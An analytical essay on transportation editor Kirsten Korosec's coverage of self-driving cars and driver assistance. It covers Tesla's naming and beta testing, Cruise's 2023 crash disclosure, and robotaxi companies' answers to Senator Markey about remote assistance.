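# Kirsten Korosec on self-driving cars and driver assistance: her views on safety, marketing and disclosure

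## Korosec's work and which statements count as her own

Kirsten Korosec is the transportation editor of TechCrunch, a technology news site, where she writes the weekly newsletter TechCrunch Mobility. She also co-hosts the Autonocast, a podcast about the future of transportation. According to her 2024 SXSW speaker biography, *Kirsten Korosec*, she has covered electric cars and autonomous vehicles for more than a decade. In that time self-driving cars have gone from an experiment to a business. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, was giving 500,000 paid rides a week by March 2026.

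Korosec's opinions on self-driving cars and driver assistance appear in short remarks, some only a clause long, rather than in a manifesto. The newsletters containing these remarks also include her colleagues' reporting, quotations from other people and paid advertising, so anyone describing her views first needs to establish which words are hers.

Korosec freelanced for more than a decade and spent five and a half years at CBS Interactive and its business site BNET, according to Chris Roush in *TechCrunch promotes Korosec to transportation editor*. Her work also appeared in The Verge, The Hill and MIT's Technology Review. In March 2014 she began contributing to Fortune on the business of cars, energy and technology. Fortune's index of her articles, *Kirsten Korosec*, lists fifteen consecutive pieces from 13 January to 3 February 2016, and six of them have self-driving cars in the headline.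 The earliest of the six is "Humans Saved Google's Self-Driving Cars From 13 Accidents". She wrote about human backup again in a 2018 Fortune piece on Phantom Auto, a startup whose staff could drive cars remotely.

Talking Biz News reported that TechCrunch hired her that year to cover cars and transportation. TechCrunch later made her transportation editor. According to *Kirsten Korosec*, a biography for the Las Vegas technology show CES, she also edits climate-technology coverage, co-founded the Autonocast and co-hosts Equity, TechCrunch's podcast on startups.

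The newsletter goes out on Fridays in a regular format. An issue such as Korosec's *The $12B man, and the AI skills arms race comes for automotive* (2026) opens with a commentary, has a section called "A little bird" for tips from insiders, lists the week's investments and takeovers, and summarizes other news in a few sentences per item. She makes most of her arguments in the opening commentary, but she may also give an opinion in parentheses within a news item.

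### Who is driving, and who is responsible

Many of her remarks depend on a distinction that product names blur.

Driver assistance is software that steers, brakes or accelerates while a human driver supervises it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is driver assistance despite its name. However much of the driving the software does, the person behind the wheel has to watch the road throughout, take over when the software gets something wrong, and answer for the result. In January 2026 Korosec reported that Alex Roy, one of her Autonocast co-hosts, had travelled from Los Angeles to New York in a Tesla whose software, by Roy's account, drove all 3,081 miles and parked the car at chargers along the way. Roy was still the responsible driver throughout the trip.

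An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a particular part of a city, and nobody supervises it from the driver's seat. The usual example is a Waymo robotaxi, a car for hire whose passenger has no duties. If the car breaks a traffic rule, there is no driver to ticket, so California's new rules let the police cite the company.

Companies reach that stage by testing with a safety operator, a person in the vehicle who can take over. While the operator is there, a human again has the duty to step in, but one who works for the company rather than a customer. Operators do not always sit behind the wheel; in Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, they rode in the front passenger seat.

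People remain part of the system even when there is no operator in the car. In remote assistance, a Waymo car's software sends a request for information when it cannot resolve a situation, a worker in an office answers, and the software continues driving. In remote driving, also called teleoperation, a person outside the car drives it directly. Tesla has said that its remote assistance staff may take direct control as a last resort, and Korosec pointed out in passing that this is "a very different thing" from remote assistance.

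Two public agencies come up often in her coverage. One, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is the US regulator that investigates vehicle defects and collects crash reports. Its investigations move up in stages, and the highest, an "engineering analysis", has to come before the agency tells a company to issue a recall. Korosec reported in March 2026 that an investigation into Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in poor visibility had reached that stage. A recall can involve a software update instead of a trip to a garage, as Waymo's did for nearly 4,000 vehicles in May 2026.

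The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deploying automated vehicles, with separate permits for testing with and without a safety operator. Permits are therefore a quick way to check companies' announcements. When Tesla removed the human monitors from its Austin robotaxis in December 2025, Korosec called it a milestone. She added that, according to the DMV, Tesla had not applied to test without a safety operator in California.

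### Three kinds of evidence

The best evidence of what Korosec thinks is a judgement she makes in the first person, because it needs no interpretation. On 20 February 2026, during a dispute over Waymo's remote staff in the Philippines, Korosec wrote "I have argued for years" that companies need to explain better what happens behind the scenes. She thought most had avoided the topic, perhaps to make their technology seem more magical, and concluded that "mystery breeds mistrust".

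Other remarks in her own voice express less definite views. In December 2025 she was "not sure I am a fan" of "universal hands-free", the carmaker Rivian's name for a driver-assistance feature, but gave no reason. Two weeks earlier Korosec had written that autonomous vehicle technology was scaling and the pace quickening, and asked, "But should it?" She then described reports of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses and the death of a cat under a Waymo robotaxi, and put the question to her readers in a poll. She did not answer it herself, so quoting the line as a call to slow down would be a mistake. On 1 May 2026 she came closer to taking a position. People in the industry had told her that data on robotaxis' traffic violations would matter more to the California DMV than a fine, and she asked, "Why not both?", which suggests that she saw a case for fines as well.

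Some of the text under Korosec's byline is not hers, and even "I" may refer to someone else. The issue of 12 December 2025 opens with an account of a Rivian event by Sean O'Kane, a senior reporter at TechCrunch, which Korosec introduced as his, with "a few of my thoughts sprinkled in". The "I" who reports asking Rivian's chief executive a question is almost certainly O'Kane. Korosec's own thoughts are not marked, so none of the account can safely count as her opinion. The flat prediction in the issue of 27 March 2026 that AI will eliminate 300 million jobs within five years is advertising copy for another newsletter.

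Her choices as a reporter are weaker evidence, but there are many of them and they follow a pattern. Korosec keeps adding to a company's news the thing that a hurried reader would miss:

- Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, planned to offer its cars through the Uber app in Las Vegas. It could not deploy them commercially, she noted, until it had an exemption from federal safety standards, because they have no steering wheel.
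- Volkswagen and Uber planned a robotaxi service in Los Angeles for late 2026. "Caveat!" she wrote: it would start with safety operators on board.
- Aurora had begun hauling goods for a new customer in driverless trucks in Texas. The trucks still had human observers in the cab, who, the company told TechCrunch, cannot operate the vehicle.
- Waymo updated its software to help its cars avoid flooded roads. The company had not fully solved the problem.

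All four notes date from between 13 March and 15 May 2026. They are good evidence of what she thinks readers should know, but weak evidence that she disapproves of robotaxis. In at least one such note, she defended Waymo. A source close to Uber told her that a Waymo car takes up to 30% longer than a human driver to reach a destination, partly because it tends to avoid manoeuvres such as unprotected left turns. Korosec reported this but added that she had been in lots of Waymos and that they "can absolutely handle" left turns.

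Her quotations from other people are the weakest evidence of her own views. On 20 March 2026 she quoted Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, saying that "the ChatGPT moment of self-driving cars has arrived". Two weeks later she titled an issue "A stunning lack of transparency". If quoting meant endorsing, she would have gone from promoter to critic in those two weeks.

The phrase in that April title comes from Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, who had asked seven companies how often their vehicles rely on remote staff and got no figure from any of them. Korosec put the phrase in quotation marks, credited Markey, and sent readers to O'Kane for the detailed report. Her own argument before the quotation is that remote assistance is an issue for the whole technology, not only for Waymo, and that Markey's report "makes my point". After it, she says that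 the matter is not going away and that "silence will not defuse the matter". She is predicting that companies will not make the political question disappear by refusing to answer it. She does not say that she is stunned or that the companies' vehicles are unsafe. She does hold that companies should explain themselves, but the passage to cite for that view is the one of 20 February.

### How she checks what companies say

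On 13 February 2026 Korosec called earnings season one of her four favourite times of the year. She said required filings "cut through a lot of the marketing noise" that companies put out the rest of the time, and help her judge what is at stake for those companies. She meant financial reports, and went straight on to discuss Rivian's. The remark was not about crash reports or other safety filings.

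She had applied this check to Tesla two weeks before. Elon Musk, its chief executive, had spent the past year presenting Tesla as an AI and robotics company. Korosec compared this "aspirational branding", as she called it, with the company's 2025 accounts, which didn't support it. Of $94.8 billion in revenue, $69.5 billion, or about 73%, came from selling and leasing electric cars and from related regulatory credits. Subscriptions to Full Self-Driving were only one part of "services and other", a category that also includes charging and parts and made up about an eighth of the total.

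Filings of this sort contain good information on where a company's money comes from but none on how its cars drive, such as whether a robotaxi stops for a school bus.

Korosec tries the cars herself. In February 2026 she tested the hands-free driver assistance in a Lucid Air sedan. Lucid's system had not impressed her on earlier drives, when the car drifted from side to side in its lane or kept so near the edge that it came uncomfortably close to big trucks. This time it seemed to her that Lucid had fixed these faults. She also held a phone in front of her face to see whether the system would let her stop paying attention, and it warned her almost at once. One car in one week is a small sample, but the phone test checks the weak point of driver assistance, which is safe only while the human keeps watching.

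Much of the rest comes from insiders. Before writing about California's new rules for automated vehicles, Korosec spent several days talking to engineers and policy staff at the companies. They had strong opinions but few would share them publicly, so she turned to the comments that the industry had filed with the state. Anonymous tips have a weakness, since the people who offer them often have a stake in the story. The source for Waymo's slow journeys, for example, was close to Uber, which partners with Waymo in some cities and competes with it for riders. It helps that Korosec usually indicates where a tip comes from, has left the slot for tips empty when she could verify nothing, and labels her own inferences, such as her "educated guess" in May 2026 about why Uber's investment in the robotaxi developer Nuro might be about to grow.

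She also polls her readers on questions such as whether companies should scale faster or "tap the brakes". The results are evidence about her audience, specifically the readers who choose to vote. Korosec named her own pick after a light-hearted poll in early 2026 on what Musk should call a merged company, but she named none in the December poll on the pace of self-driving cars.

All these first-person judgements date from between December 2025 and May 2026 and show what she thought at that time. The Fortune pieces on Google's test cars are about ten years older. By her own account ("I have argued for years"), one of the opinions is older too, but that phrase doesn't give the date or wording of earlier versions. Headlines from 2016 don't either, because they show only the subject of an article and editors often write them. The Autonocast had reached episode 361 by April 2026, and she may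 well have expressed some of these views more bluntly there, or expressed different ones.

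## Self-driving promises, product names and testing on public roads, 2016 to 2026

### Promises and postponements

Of the six headlines about self-driving cars in Fortune's index of Korosec's work from early 2016, five are about plans. General Motors was putting its self-driving push "Into a Higher Gear", Google was preparing to expand its programme to four more cities, and the US government was trying to "Hit the Gas". The sixth is about how well the cars drove, and reported that humans had saved Google's cars from 13 accidents. None of the headlines gives a launch date, so they are not evidence of whether Korosec believed or doubted such dates.

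On 13 March 2026, Korosec called 2016 "a hyped year" for autonomous vehicles. Four weeks later, she recalled that startups at the time had seemed to get an investment offer instantly if their pitch included the words "self-driving". Her example of the hype was Otto, a self-driving truck startup that Uber bought in 2016. The deal went wrong almost at once, and Waymo sued Uber for theft of trade secrets. She formed these views with hindsight, and they may not match what she thought at Fortune.

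At TechCrunch she covered some of the setbacks that followed. Uber stopped testing after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and returned to public roads that December. Ford postponed the planned launch of its self-driving service from 2021 to 2022. Both stories reported company decisions, and her coverage of Ford's delay doesn't show that she had doubted the 2021 date.

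Her writing before a promised date arrives is a better test. In March 2026 Uber agreed to buy 10,000 robotaxis from Rivian for a service due to start in San Francisco and Miami in 2028. Korosec pointed out that Rivian had not begun producing the car, the R2, that it had not tested or deployed a self-driving system designed for robotaxis, and that the factory that was supposed to build the robotaxi was still under construction. She judged that most of the risk lay with Rivian, which had already given up its goal of making a profit in 2027 because of its spending on autonomy. She did not predict that Rivian would miss the date, but she asked her readers whether the risks were too high. About 55% of those who voted called the project a distraction.

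### Customers as testers

Waymo and most of its rivals tested their cars with safety operators who worked for them, while Tesla gave unfinished software to its customers. Hetzner (2021), in *Musk aims to roll out full self-driving to Tesla owners this month*, dated the start to October 2020, when Tesla released "autosteer on city streets" to a small group of owners as a beta, a version still under test. A picture-agency caption in Fortune's index describes a similar earlier release in China in October 2015, when Tesla gave "a select group of beta testers" Autosteer, which steers the car within its lane.

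By September 2021 about 2,000 drivers had the newer beta, according to *Only Safe Drivers Get Self-Driving*. Electrek reported that they were Tesla employees and customers the company had selected. Musk then announced a way for other owners to get access if they had bought the Full Self-Driving (FSD) package, which cost $10,000 at the time. The TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *Tesla Will Open Controversial FSD Beta Software To Owners* gave the starting date as 24 September.

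To request access, an owner pressed a button on the car's touchscreen and gave Tesla permission to assess their driving with its insurance calculator. The car then collected data on five factors, including forward-collision warnings. If the driving was "good for 7 days", in Musk's words, Tesla would grant access.

This test programme also ran late. InsideEVs' *Musk Says You Need To Be A Good Driver* noted that Tesla had meant to release the button earlier in the year but kept the group of testers small to improve safety. New testers got the software in October, and Fortune (2021) noted that they still had to supervise it at all times.

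One owner described the terms in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Rolls Out “FSD Beta Button” & “Safety Score” To Countless Tesla Owners* (2021). To sign up, drivers ticked three boxes, agreeing that Tesla could use their car's driving data, that they would stay alert with hands on the wheel whenever the beta was active, and that Tesla could take the software away at any time. The week of data was a weak check on whether drivers would stay alert, because it mainly measured how they drove. A beta tester has to watch software that usually works and step in quickly when it doesn't, which even a careful driver may do badly.

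None of the boxes concerned anybody outside the car. Vice had already raised this objection in an article about a video of an earlier beta version driving around San Jose. The software tried to drive down railway tracks, entered a parking garage by mistake and cut off another vehicle. The driver intervened to keep it from running over a kerb and the posts separating the road from space for cyclists and pedestrians. Vice's writer argued that testing the software in a Tesla made pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers beta testers too, although only the owners had accepted terms and conditions.

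Musk defended Tesla's public beta partly on practical grounds, arguing that a company's own staff cannot test every combination of hardware in all conditions, so the public has to help. More testers would also supply more data for later versions. He has also argued that the software only needs to drive better than a typical human, because humans drive badly. Vice replied that the only evidence that Tesla's software does so came from Tesla, and that software which "mostly works" still kills people when it fails. Tesla also had a financial reason to continue. Fortune reported that Musk had speculated in January 2021 that Full Self-Driving could one day bring in profits of roughly $50 billion a year.

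Taken alone, the consent objection rules out too much, because nobody on the pavement agreed to share the road with Waymo's test cars or learner drivers either. Public rules usually stand in for individual consent, and the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021) that Tesla was not following them. He separated what a system can do now from what its developer hopes it will become. Full Self-Driving was driver assistance in what it could do at the time, which is how Tesla described it to the California DMV, but it was also an automated driving system in development, and California had a law on testing those. The law allowed customers to be test drivers, because a manufacturer could designate "other persons" besides employees and contractors. Tesla warned in its instructions that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst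 time", which to Smith showed that the company was enlisting drivers in a test.

Smith conceded that the line between testing a product and selling it was unclear and becoming more so. His argument is still the stronger of the two, because he points to a duty that other developers accepted and Tesla did not.

Korosec makes neither argument in her newsletters from January to May 2026. The word "controversial" in TechCrunch's 2021 headline shows that there was a dispute, but not whether she took a side. She comes closest in a passage on Waymo from 27 March 2026. Her colleague Sean O'Kane had found at least six cases in which police or other emergency workers had to move a stuck robotaxi by hand. Korosec suggested that readers who shrugged at this "think about what's coming" as more companies launch. Her concern there is the burden on a public service, and she doesn't say that the public should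 have been asked first.

### Hardware 3

In April 2026, Musk admitted on an earnings call that millions of Tesla owners would need hardware upgrades to run a future version of Full Self-Driving that requires no human supervision. Tesla sold their cars, which have a set of equipment called Hardware 3, between 2019 and 2023. In September 2021, during that period, Full Self-Driving cost $10,000 and Musk was inviting owners to help test it.

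Korosec made this the main subject of her 24 April issue, titled "Elon's admission". Drawing on O'Kane's report, she wrote that owners had spent years pressing Tesla and Musk for a clear answer on whether their cars could run the advanced version. She added that Tesla had not yet released that version or proved that it could. (Tesla's robotaxis in Austin did run software that the company called "unsupervised", but those were modified cars in a limited service.) She noted that the admission had financial and legal implications for Tesla, but did not say what the legal ones were.

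Each car would need a physical upgrade, and Musk said Tesla would have to set up "microfactories" in several major cities to service potentially millions of them. Korosec wrote that this part "made me guffaw". She expected the work to be expensive and thought it might account for part of Tesla's capital spending, which the company had just raised to $25 billion for the year.

Korosec was ridiculing the plan to upgrade the cars, and the company for taking years to say they needed it. She does not say in the passage that unsupervised driving is impossible, or that an upgraded car would fail at it.

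Former Tesla engineers and founders of other companies in the industry were among the readers who wrote to Korosec about the call. She described their messages as "schadenfreude-tinted" and quoted none of them. Like her anonymous tipsters, these readers may have had a stake in the story. Their messages are evidence that the admission caused a stir among insiders, but not evidence about the hardware.

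In January 2026, Tesla said it would drop the one-time fee for Full Self-Driving, by then $8,000, and sell the software only by monthly subscription. Korosec read this as a way to book more revenue from it. The change also shifts risk from customers to Tesla, because subscribers can stop paying if the unsupervised version never arrives, an option that people who paid in full in 2021 don't have.

### The name "Autopilot"

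Tesla introduced its driver-assistance system Autopilot in 2014. Korosec made her clearest statement about the name on 23 January 2026, the week Tesla discontinued the product. She wrote that Autopilot was "instantly popular and controversial", partly because its name "implied the system was more capable than it actually was", and she did not attribute this view to critics. In the next sentence she reminded readers that the driver stays responsible.

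A California judge had similarly ruled in December 2025 that Tesla had engaged in deceptive marketing by overstating what Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) could do. Tesla faced a 30-day suspension of its licences to make and sell cars in the state, but had 60 days to comply. Korosec saw two possible reasons for the end of Autopilot. Owners who lost the free steering feature might pay for FSD, and the change might satisfy the DMV. She wrote that it was "a rather bold move" to drop one name "while cashing in on FSD".

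On 20 February Korosec reported that the DMV would not suspend Tesla's licences because the company had stopped using the term "Autopilot" to market its vehicles in California. She called this a win for Tesla, but contrasted it with the company's recent failure to overturn a $243 million verdict over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, a case it could have settled for $60 million.

Tesla was left with "Full Self-Driving", the name that makes the larger claim. Smith had called it very misleading in 2021 because the cars still needed human drivers. Tesla now adds "(Supervised)" to the name, which answers part of that complaint but contradicts the words before it. Korosec's phrase "rather bold" suggests that she noticed the irony, but her explicit criticism is of "Autopilot", not "Full Self-Driving".

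On 17 April she also wrote briefly about a new Tesla app that made it easier for owners to subscribe to Full Self-Driving and gave them statistics on how, and how often, they used it. Korosec wrote that this might not be huge news, but it caught her eye "because of the gamified qualities of these new stats". She didn't say why that mattered. One plausible worry is that rewarding people for using driver assistance does nothing to make them watch the road. Five weeks earlier she had reported that two drivers in fatal crashes in 2024, both using Ford's hands-free system, were probably distracted just before impact. Tesla had made a game of driving data before, and the 2021 owner's account in CleanTechnica includes a step headed "Watch Tesla Safety Score Obsessively". But that score rewarded careful driving, while the new statistics track use of the software.

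### Reading announcements closely

In March 2026 Korosec reported an unusually clear case of a company weakening a claim when questioned. At an investor day that month, Lucid showed a robotaxi concept, and its interim chief executive, Marc Winterhoff, said on stage that Lucid was "working on a dedicated Lucid Robotaxi". The company later told TechCrunch that it was not actively developing the vehicle, which was just a concept. Korosec published both statements on 13 March, along with a tip that the project was only two or three months old, and wondered how long Lucid would really take to put such a car on the road.

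Her other corrections are smaller and mostly concern single words. Her "Caveat!" of 10 April about the safety operators in Volkswagen and Uber's service included a date for removing them, 2027. She also thought "microbus" was a bit of an overstatement for a vehicle with four seats. Her note of 8 May qualified the word "driverless" for Aurora's trucks, which had observers on board. The word was defensible because the observers could not drive, and Korosec credited the company with "some progress".

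She treated Tesla the same way in January, when it began offering robotaxi rides in Austin with no safety operator in the front seat. Korosec told readers that some of the fleet still carried operators and that a chase car apparently followed the cars that did not. "Still, it is notable," she wrote, and took it as a sign that Tesla was moving towards a broader expansion.

Korosec also adds caveats when she covers subjects other than self-driving cars. In March the Chinese carmaker BYD unveiled a battery pack that it said could charge from 10% to 70% in five minutes. Korosec called it "certainly a game changer" but added "an important caveat", that the pack needs a specific charger. This makes it less likely that her notes on Volkswagen or Aurora reflect hostility to automated driving.

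### Doubts about claims and doubts about cars

Korosec gives credit when a product performs well. She wrote on 6 February 2026 that Waymo's acceleration over the previous 18 months was "undeniable". Waymo was then running commercial services in six markets and had more than tripled its annual volume in 2025, to 15 million rides. Her doubts in that issue were that Waymo still had to cut its costs and cope with closer attention from regulators, and that it lacked Tesla's ability to build its own cars and make them cheaper through scale. She expected some readers to "fight me" on the last point, which favours Tesla.

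Two weeks later she tested the Lucid Air and changed her mind about its driver assistance, which she was "happy to report" had improved. Three weeks after praising the system she had driven, she questioned Lucid's robotaxi, which existed only as a concept.

Korosec's coverage of the Tesla Model Y's 8 May result is weaker evidence, since it doesn't include her own judgement. She reported that the later-release 2026 Model Y was the first vehicle to meet a new federal benchmark, four pass-fail tests of driver assistance that NHTSA had added to its car-safety ratings. The tests cover features such as lane keeping and automatic braking for pedestrians, so they don't assess Full Self-Driving. But she credited Tesla without adding a caveat, which a writer determined to disparage the company would probably not have done.

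She has also asked readers to set aside their skepticism. In January 2026 the robotaxi company Motional, which had paused its operations, returned with what it called an AI-first approach. Korosec had not been sure the company would survive. She took a demonstration ride, interviewed its chief executive, and told readers to look at her article "before you roll your eyes at that term".

Most of Korosec's scepticism in these months is about claims that a product does not yet support, whether made through a name, a date, a concept car or the word "driverless". An exception came on 6 March, when she described a video of a Waymo robotaxi blocking an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. An officer moved the car quickly, according to the local ambulance service. Korosec wrote that the incident "raises questions about the readiness of the technology". No company had exaggerated anything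 in this case, so her doubts extend to the technology as well as the marketing. The remark is compatible with her "undeniable" passage from February, since a service can grow very fast before it is ready for every emergency.

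## What robotaxi companies disclose, 2023 to 2026

### Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a safety operator, saying the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had shown its officials video only up to the first stop and had not mentioned the dragging, which the officials learned about from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown them the whole video. A law firm working for Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators, sometimes over a faulty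 internet connection, and had not described the dragging aloud. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had given a frank account, because the DMV also judged its cars unsafe. But a frank account would have spared the company the accusation of misleading regulators, which it faced for another year.

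In February 2026, Korosec wrote that most companies had avoided explaining remote guidance. She added that many of them "no longer exist", which is true of Cruise, though she did not name it. The DMV accused Cruise of hiding part of a crash, not its use of remote staff.

### How remote assistance works

Cruise had remote assistants in Arizona who helped its cars find a route or identify an object, as the vehicle-safety specialist Phil Koopman noted in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. The most detailed accounts of this work are in letters that seven companies sent to Senator Ed Markey in February and March 2026, and Waymo's is the fullest. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compared Aurora's staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

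When a Waymo car encounters something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, it sends a request to the remote staff, sometimes even when the software is confident enough to proceed. Waymo's system routes the request to an available agent certified for that type of question. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to which path to take around an obstacle. The agent reviews the situation, usually answers within seconds, and returns to a pool to await a request from any other car.

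Waymo's software keeps driving while it waits for an agent to answer a request. Waymo says the software resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent replies. When an answer arrives, the software checks it against what the sensors detect, and may follow, delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's example videos, the car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.

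Motional's cars normally stop first, then send an agent a question and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pickup area.

In remote driving, by contrast, a person elsewhere steers and brakes, so any delay in the connection is dangerous. Waymo reported a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. At 30 miles per hour a car travels 11 feet in 250 milliseconds, so a remote driver would see the road as it looked 11 feet earlier, and the command to brake would take more time to reach the car. The delay matters much less when software in the car does the braking.

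The boundary between the two is less clear than the companies' descriptions suggest. According to Tesla's letter, its operators can take control as a last resort only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained American staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

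In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman went further and argued that a person can be a driver just by providing an input, even without an accelerator. On his account, a Waymo car asking for help might briefly become "Level 2" (the industry's term for driver assistance) and then return to "Level 4" (automated driving within set conditions). This is most plausible when the car cannot continue without an answer, and much less plausible when the software resolves the request itself.

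Outsiders had little basis for judging which situation was typical. After a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stopped in intersections in December 2025, Smith repeated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he did not know what the system did while waiting for remote help. He would classify it as Level 4 if it kept moving safely or reached a suitably safe state. Waymo answered in its February letter that the software keeps making its own decisions and can pull over if it loses the connection, though the cars in the intersections had evidently not done so.

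### The Senate hearing and Waymo's defence

On 4 February 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee discussed national rules for automated vehicles at its hearing *Hit the Road, Mac*. Senator Markey asked Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, where the company's remote staff worked. Peña said some were in the Philippines but could not say how many, according to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns*. He also said the staff did not drive the cars and that their guidance was "just one additional input", Carscoops reported. Markey called the use of overseas staff "completely unacceptable", citing safety and American jobs.

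Markey also said that these workers might have to intervene "in a split second", as quoted in SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars*. That would be true of remote drivers, but Waymo's agents take seconds to answer, and the company says its cars do not depend on them to avoid collisions.

The concern was bipartisan. Republican Representative Buddy Carter had also raised it, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing* described support for the industry in both parties, along with a desire for reassurance about issues such as jobs.

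Waymo published its defence on 17 February, in the letter to Markey and in a blog post, *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of its agents were in the Philippines. They held Philippine driving licences, trained on American road rules and took random drug tests. A separate event response team, based entirely in the United States, dealt with collisions, the police and towing. Waymo added that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, had examined the programme in 2025 and checked that the work was remote assistance, not remote driving.

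### Forty-three cars per agent

Three days later Korosec picked out the most useful numbers in the defence. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than 4 million miles a week.

With 3,000 vehicles and 70 agents, there are about 43 vehicles per agent. Averaged over the 168 hours in a week, the fleet covers about 23,800 miles an hour, or 340 miles for every hour that one agent is on duty. Korosec's summary was that "very few workers are monitoring lots of robotaxis". She is right about the proportion, but "monitoring" is the wrong word, since Waymo says its agents do not watch cars continuously. She had described the agents' work correctly a few paragraphs earlier.

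These figures don't show how often the cars need help. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time. If requests fill half of every hour, an agent handles 60 an hour, or one for every 6 miles of driving. If requests fill only three minutes of the hour, the agent handles six, or one for every 57 miles. Both cases fit the figures of 43 vehicles and 340 miles per agent. Waymo has not published how busy its agents are.

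The inputs are also rough. The 70 agents include the event response team, which has other work to do, and some of the 3,000 vehicles will be charging or parked at any moment. A weekly average doesn't show the busiest hours, when a shortage of agents would matter most.

### Seven companies and one missing number

Markey had asked for the missing number the day before the hearing, in letters to Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Aurora, Motional, Nuro and May Mobility. He wanted to know how many remote sessions took place per mile or per trip, and what share of them changed the vehicle's driving plan. None of the seven told him. Some gave reasons:

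- Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. It also argued that the raw number of requests was "not material", because the software resolves most of them itself.
- May Mobility replied that its rate kept changing as the technology improved, and that without a standard definition the companies' numbers would not be comparable and could mislead.
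- Nuro cited security, privacy and confidential information for the details it left out.
- Tesla skipped the question and wrote that answering some of Markey's inquiries would reveal trade secrets.

May Mobility's reason is the best of these, since a company whose cars send a request at every minor uncertainty would look worse than one whose cars send requests only when they are stuck. But Markey's second figure, the share of sessions that change the driving plan, would partly solve that problem and also address Waymo's objection that most requests are harmless. Trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold a number from newspapers than from a regulator that can protect it, and several companies did offer Markey private discussions.

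Motional came closest to disclosing how often its cars needed remote help. It said unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% later. Because it gave no total, the figures show that the mix of problems changed but not how often the cars needed help.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office published his findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* on 31 March 2026. One of the weaker findings concerns delay. His staff emphasised the extra 100 milliseconds that a message takes to reach the Philippines, but that is short compared with the seconds an agent needs to read a request and answer it. The research they cited on dangerous delays was about remote driving, and they acknowledged that nobody had established how long a delay would be dangerous in remote assistance.

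A school bus case is more damaging to the companies, all seven of which had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office pointed to an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that examines accidents, into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. Software can reject advice that conflicts with what it detects, but a car that requests help because it cannot interpret the scene may be unable to detect a wrong answer. Markey's staff asked whether the agent had an American licence and whether the agent had seen an outdated picture, but did not answer either question.

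Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey had urged federal safety officials to investigate. On 3 April Korosec reported that Markey was also working on a bill. His office slightly overstated the problem when it complained that no federal standards governed remote assistance. According to Zoox's letter, the NHTSA exemption for its demonstration vehicles expressly permits remote guidance and comes with training and reporting requirements. NHTSA can therefore already set terms for a company that needs its permission.

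Korosec's prediction in that issue that "silence will not defuse the matter" fits the companies' response to the frequency question better than it fits the rest of their replies. Waymo's letter was ten pages long, and all seven companies told Markey at least which country their remote staff worked in. Even Tesla volunteered the limits on its operators' direct control, which Korosec called an "interesting admission".

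### Would openness raise trust?

If Korosec is right that "mystery breeds mistrust", the public should put more trust in companies that explain remote assistance openly.

Remote assistance was hardly a secret. Aurora says it has discussed the idea publicly since 2019, and Waymo published an explanation with videos in 2024. The Autopian noted that people still posted videos about the hearing with titles beginning "SHOCKING REVELATION". Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, recalled that three people had contacted him afterwards, all with "a kind of 'gotcha' satisfaction". His remedy, which is close to Korosec's, is to make it normal to talk about how people and automated vehicles work together.

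Her argument stands despite this difficulty, because she asked companies to do "a better job of explaining", and a company blog post that few people read does little to achieve that. Waymo also hadn't made its use of staff in the Philippines widely known before a senator asked about it. But even a plain explanation can be misreported. Peña had said that remote staff do not drive the cars, yet Audacy's *Waymo confirms overseas remote drivers support robotaxis in rare situations* reported that Waymo had acknowledged handing control to "remote human drivers".

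A more serious objection to disclosure is that it gives critics material. In November 2023, Cruise told CNBC that its driverless cars triggered a remote session about every four to five miles, and the resulting headline was about how much the robotaxis relied on humans. This came at a bad time for Cruise, which had just lost its permits, but Waymo had a similar experience in better circumstances. Markey's office used Waymo's own delay figures against it and devoted two of its five main findings to the company's overseas staff. Aurora and Tesla gave no delay figures and received only a brief rebuke for it.

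A company that answers alone can therefore be worse off than competitors that stay silent. This helps explain their silence, and it is an argument for requiring every company to report the same figure. Korosec does not propose such a requirement in either passage.

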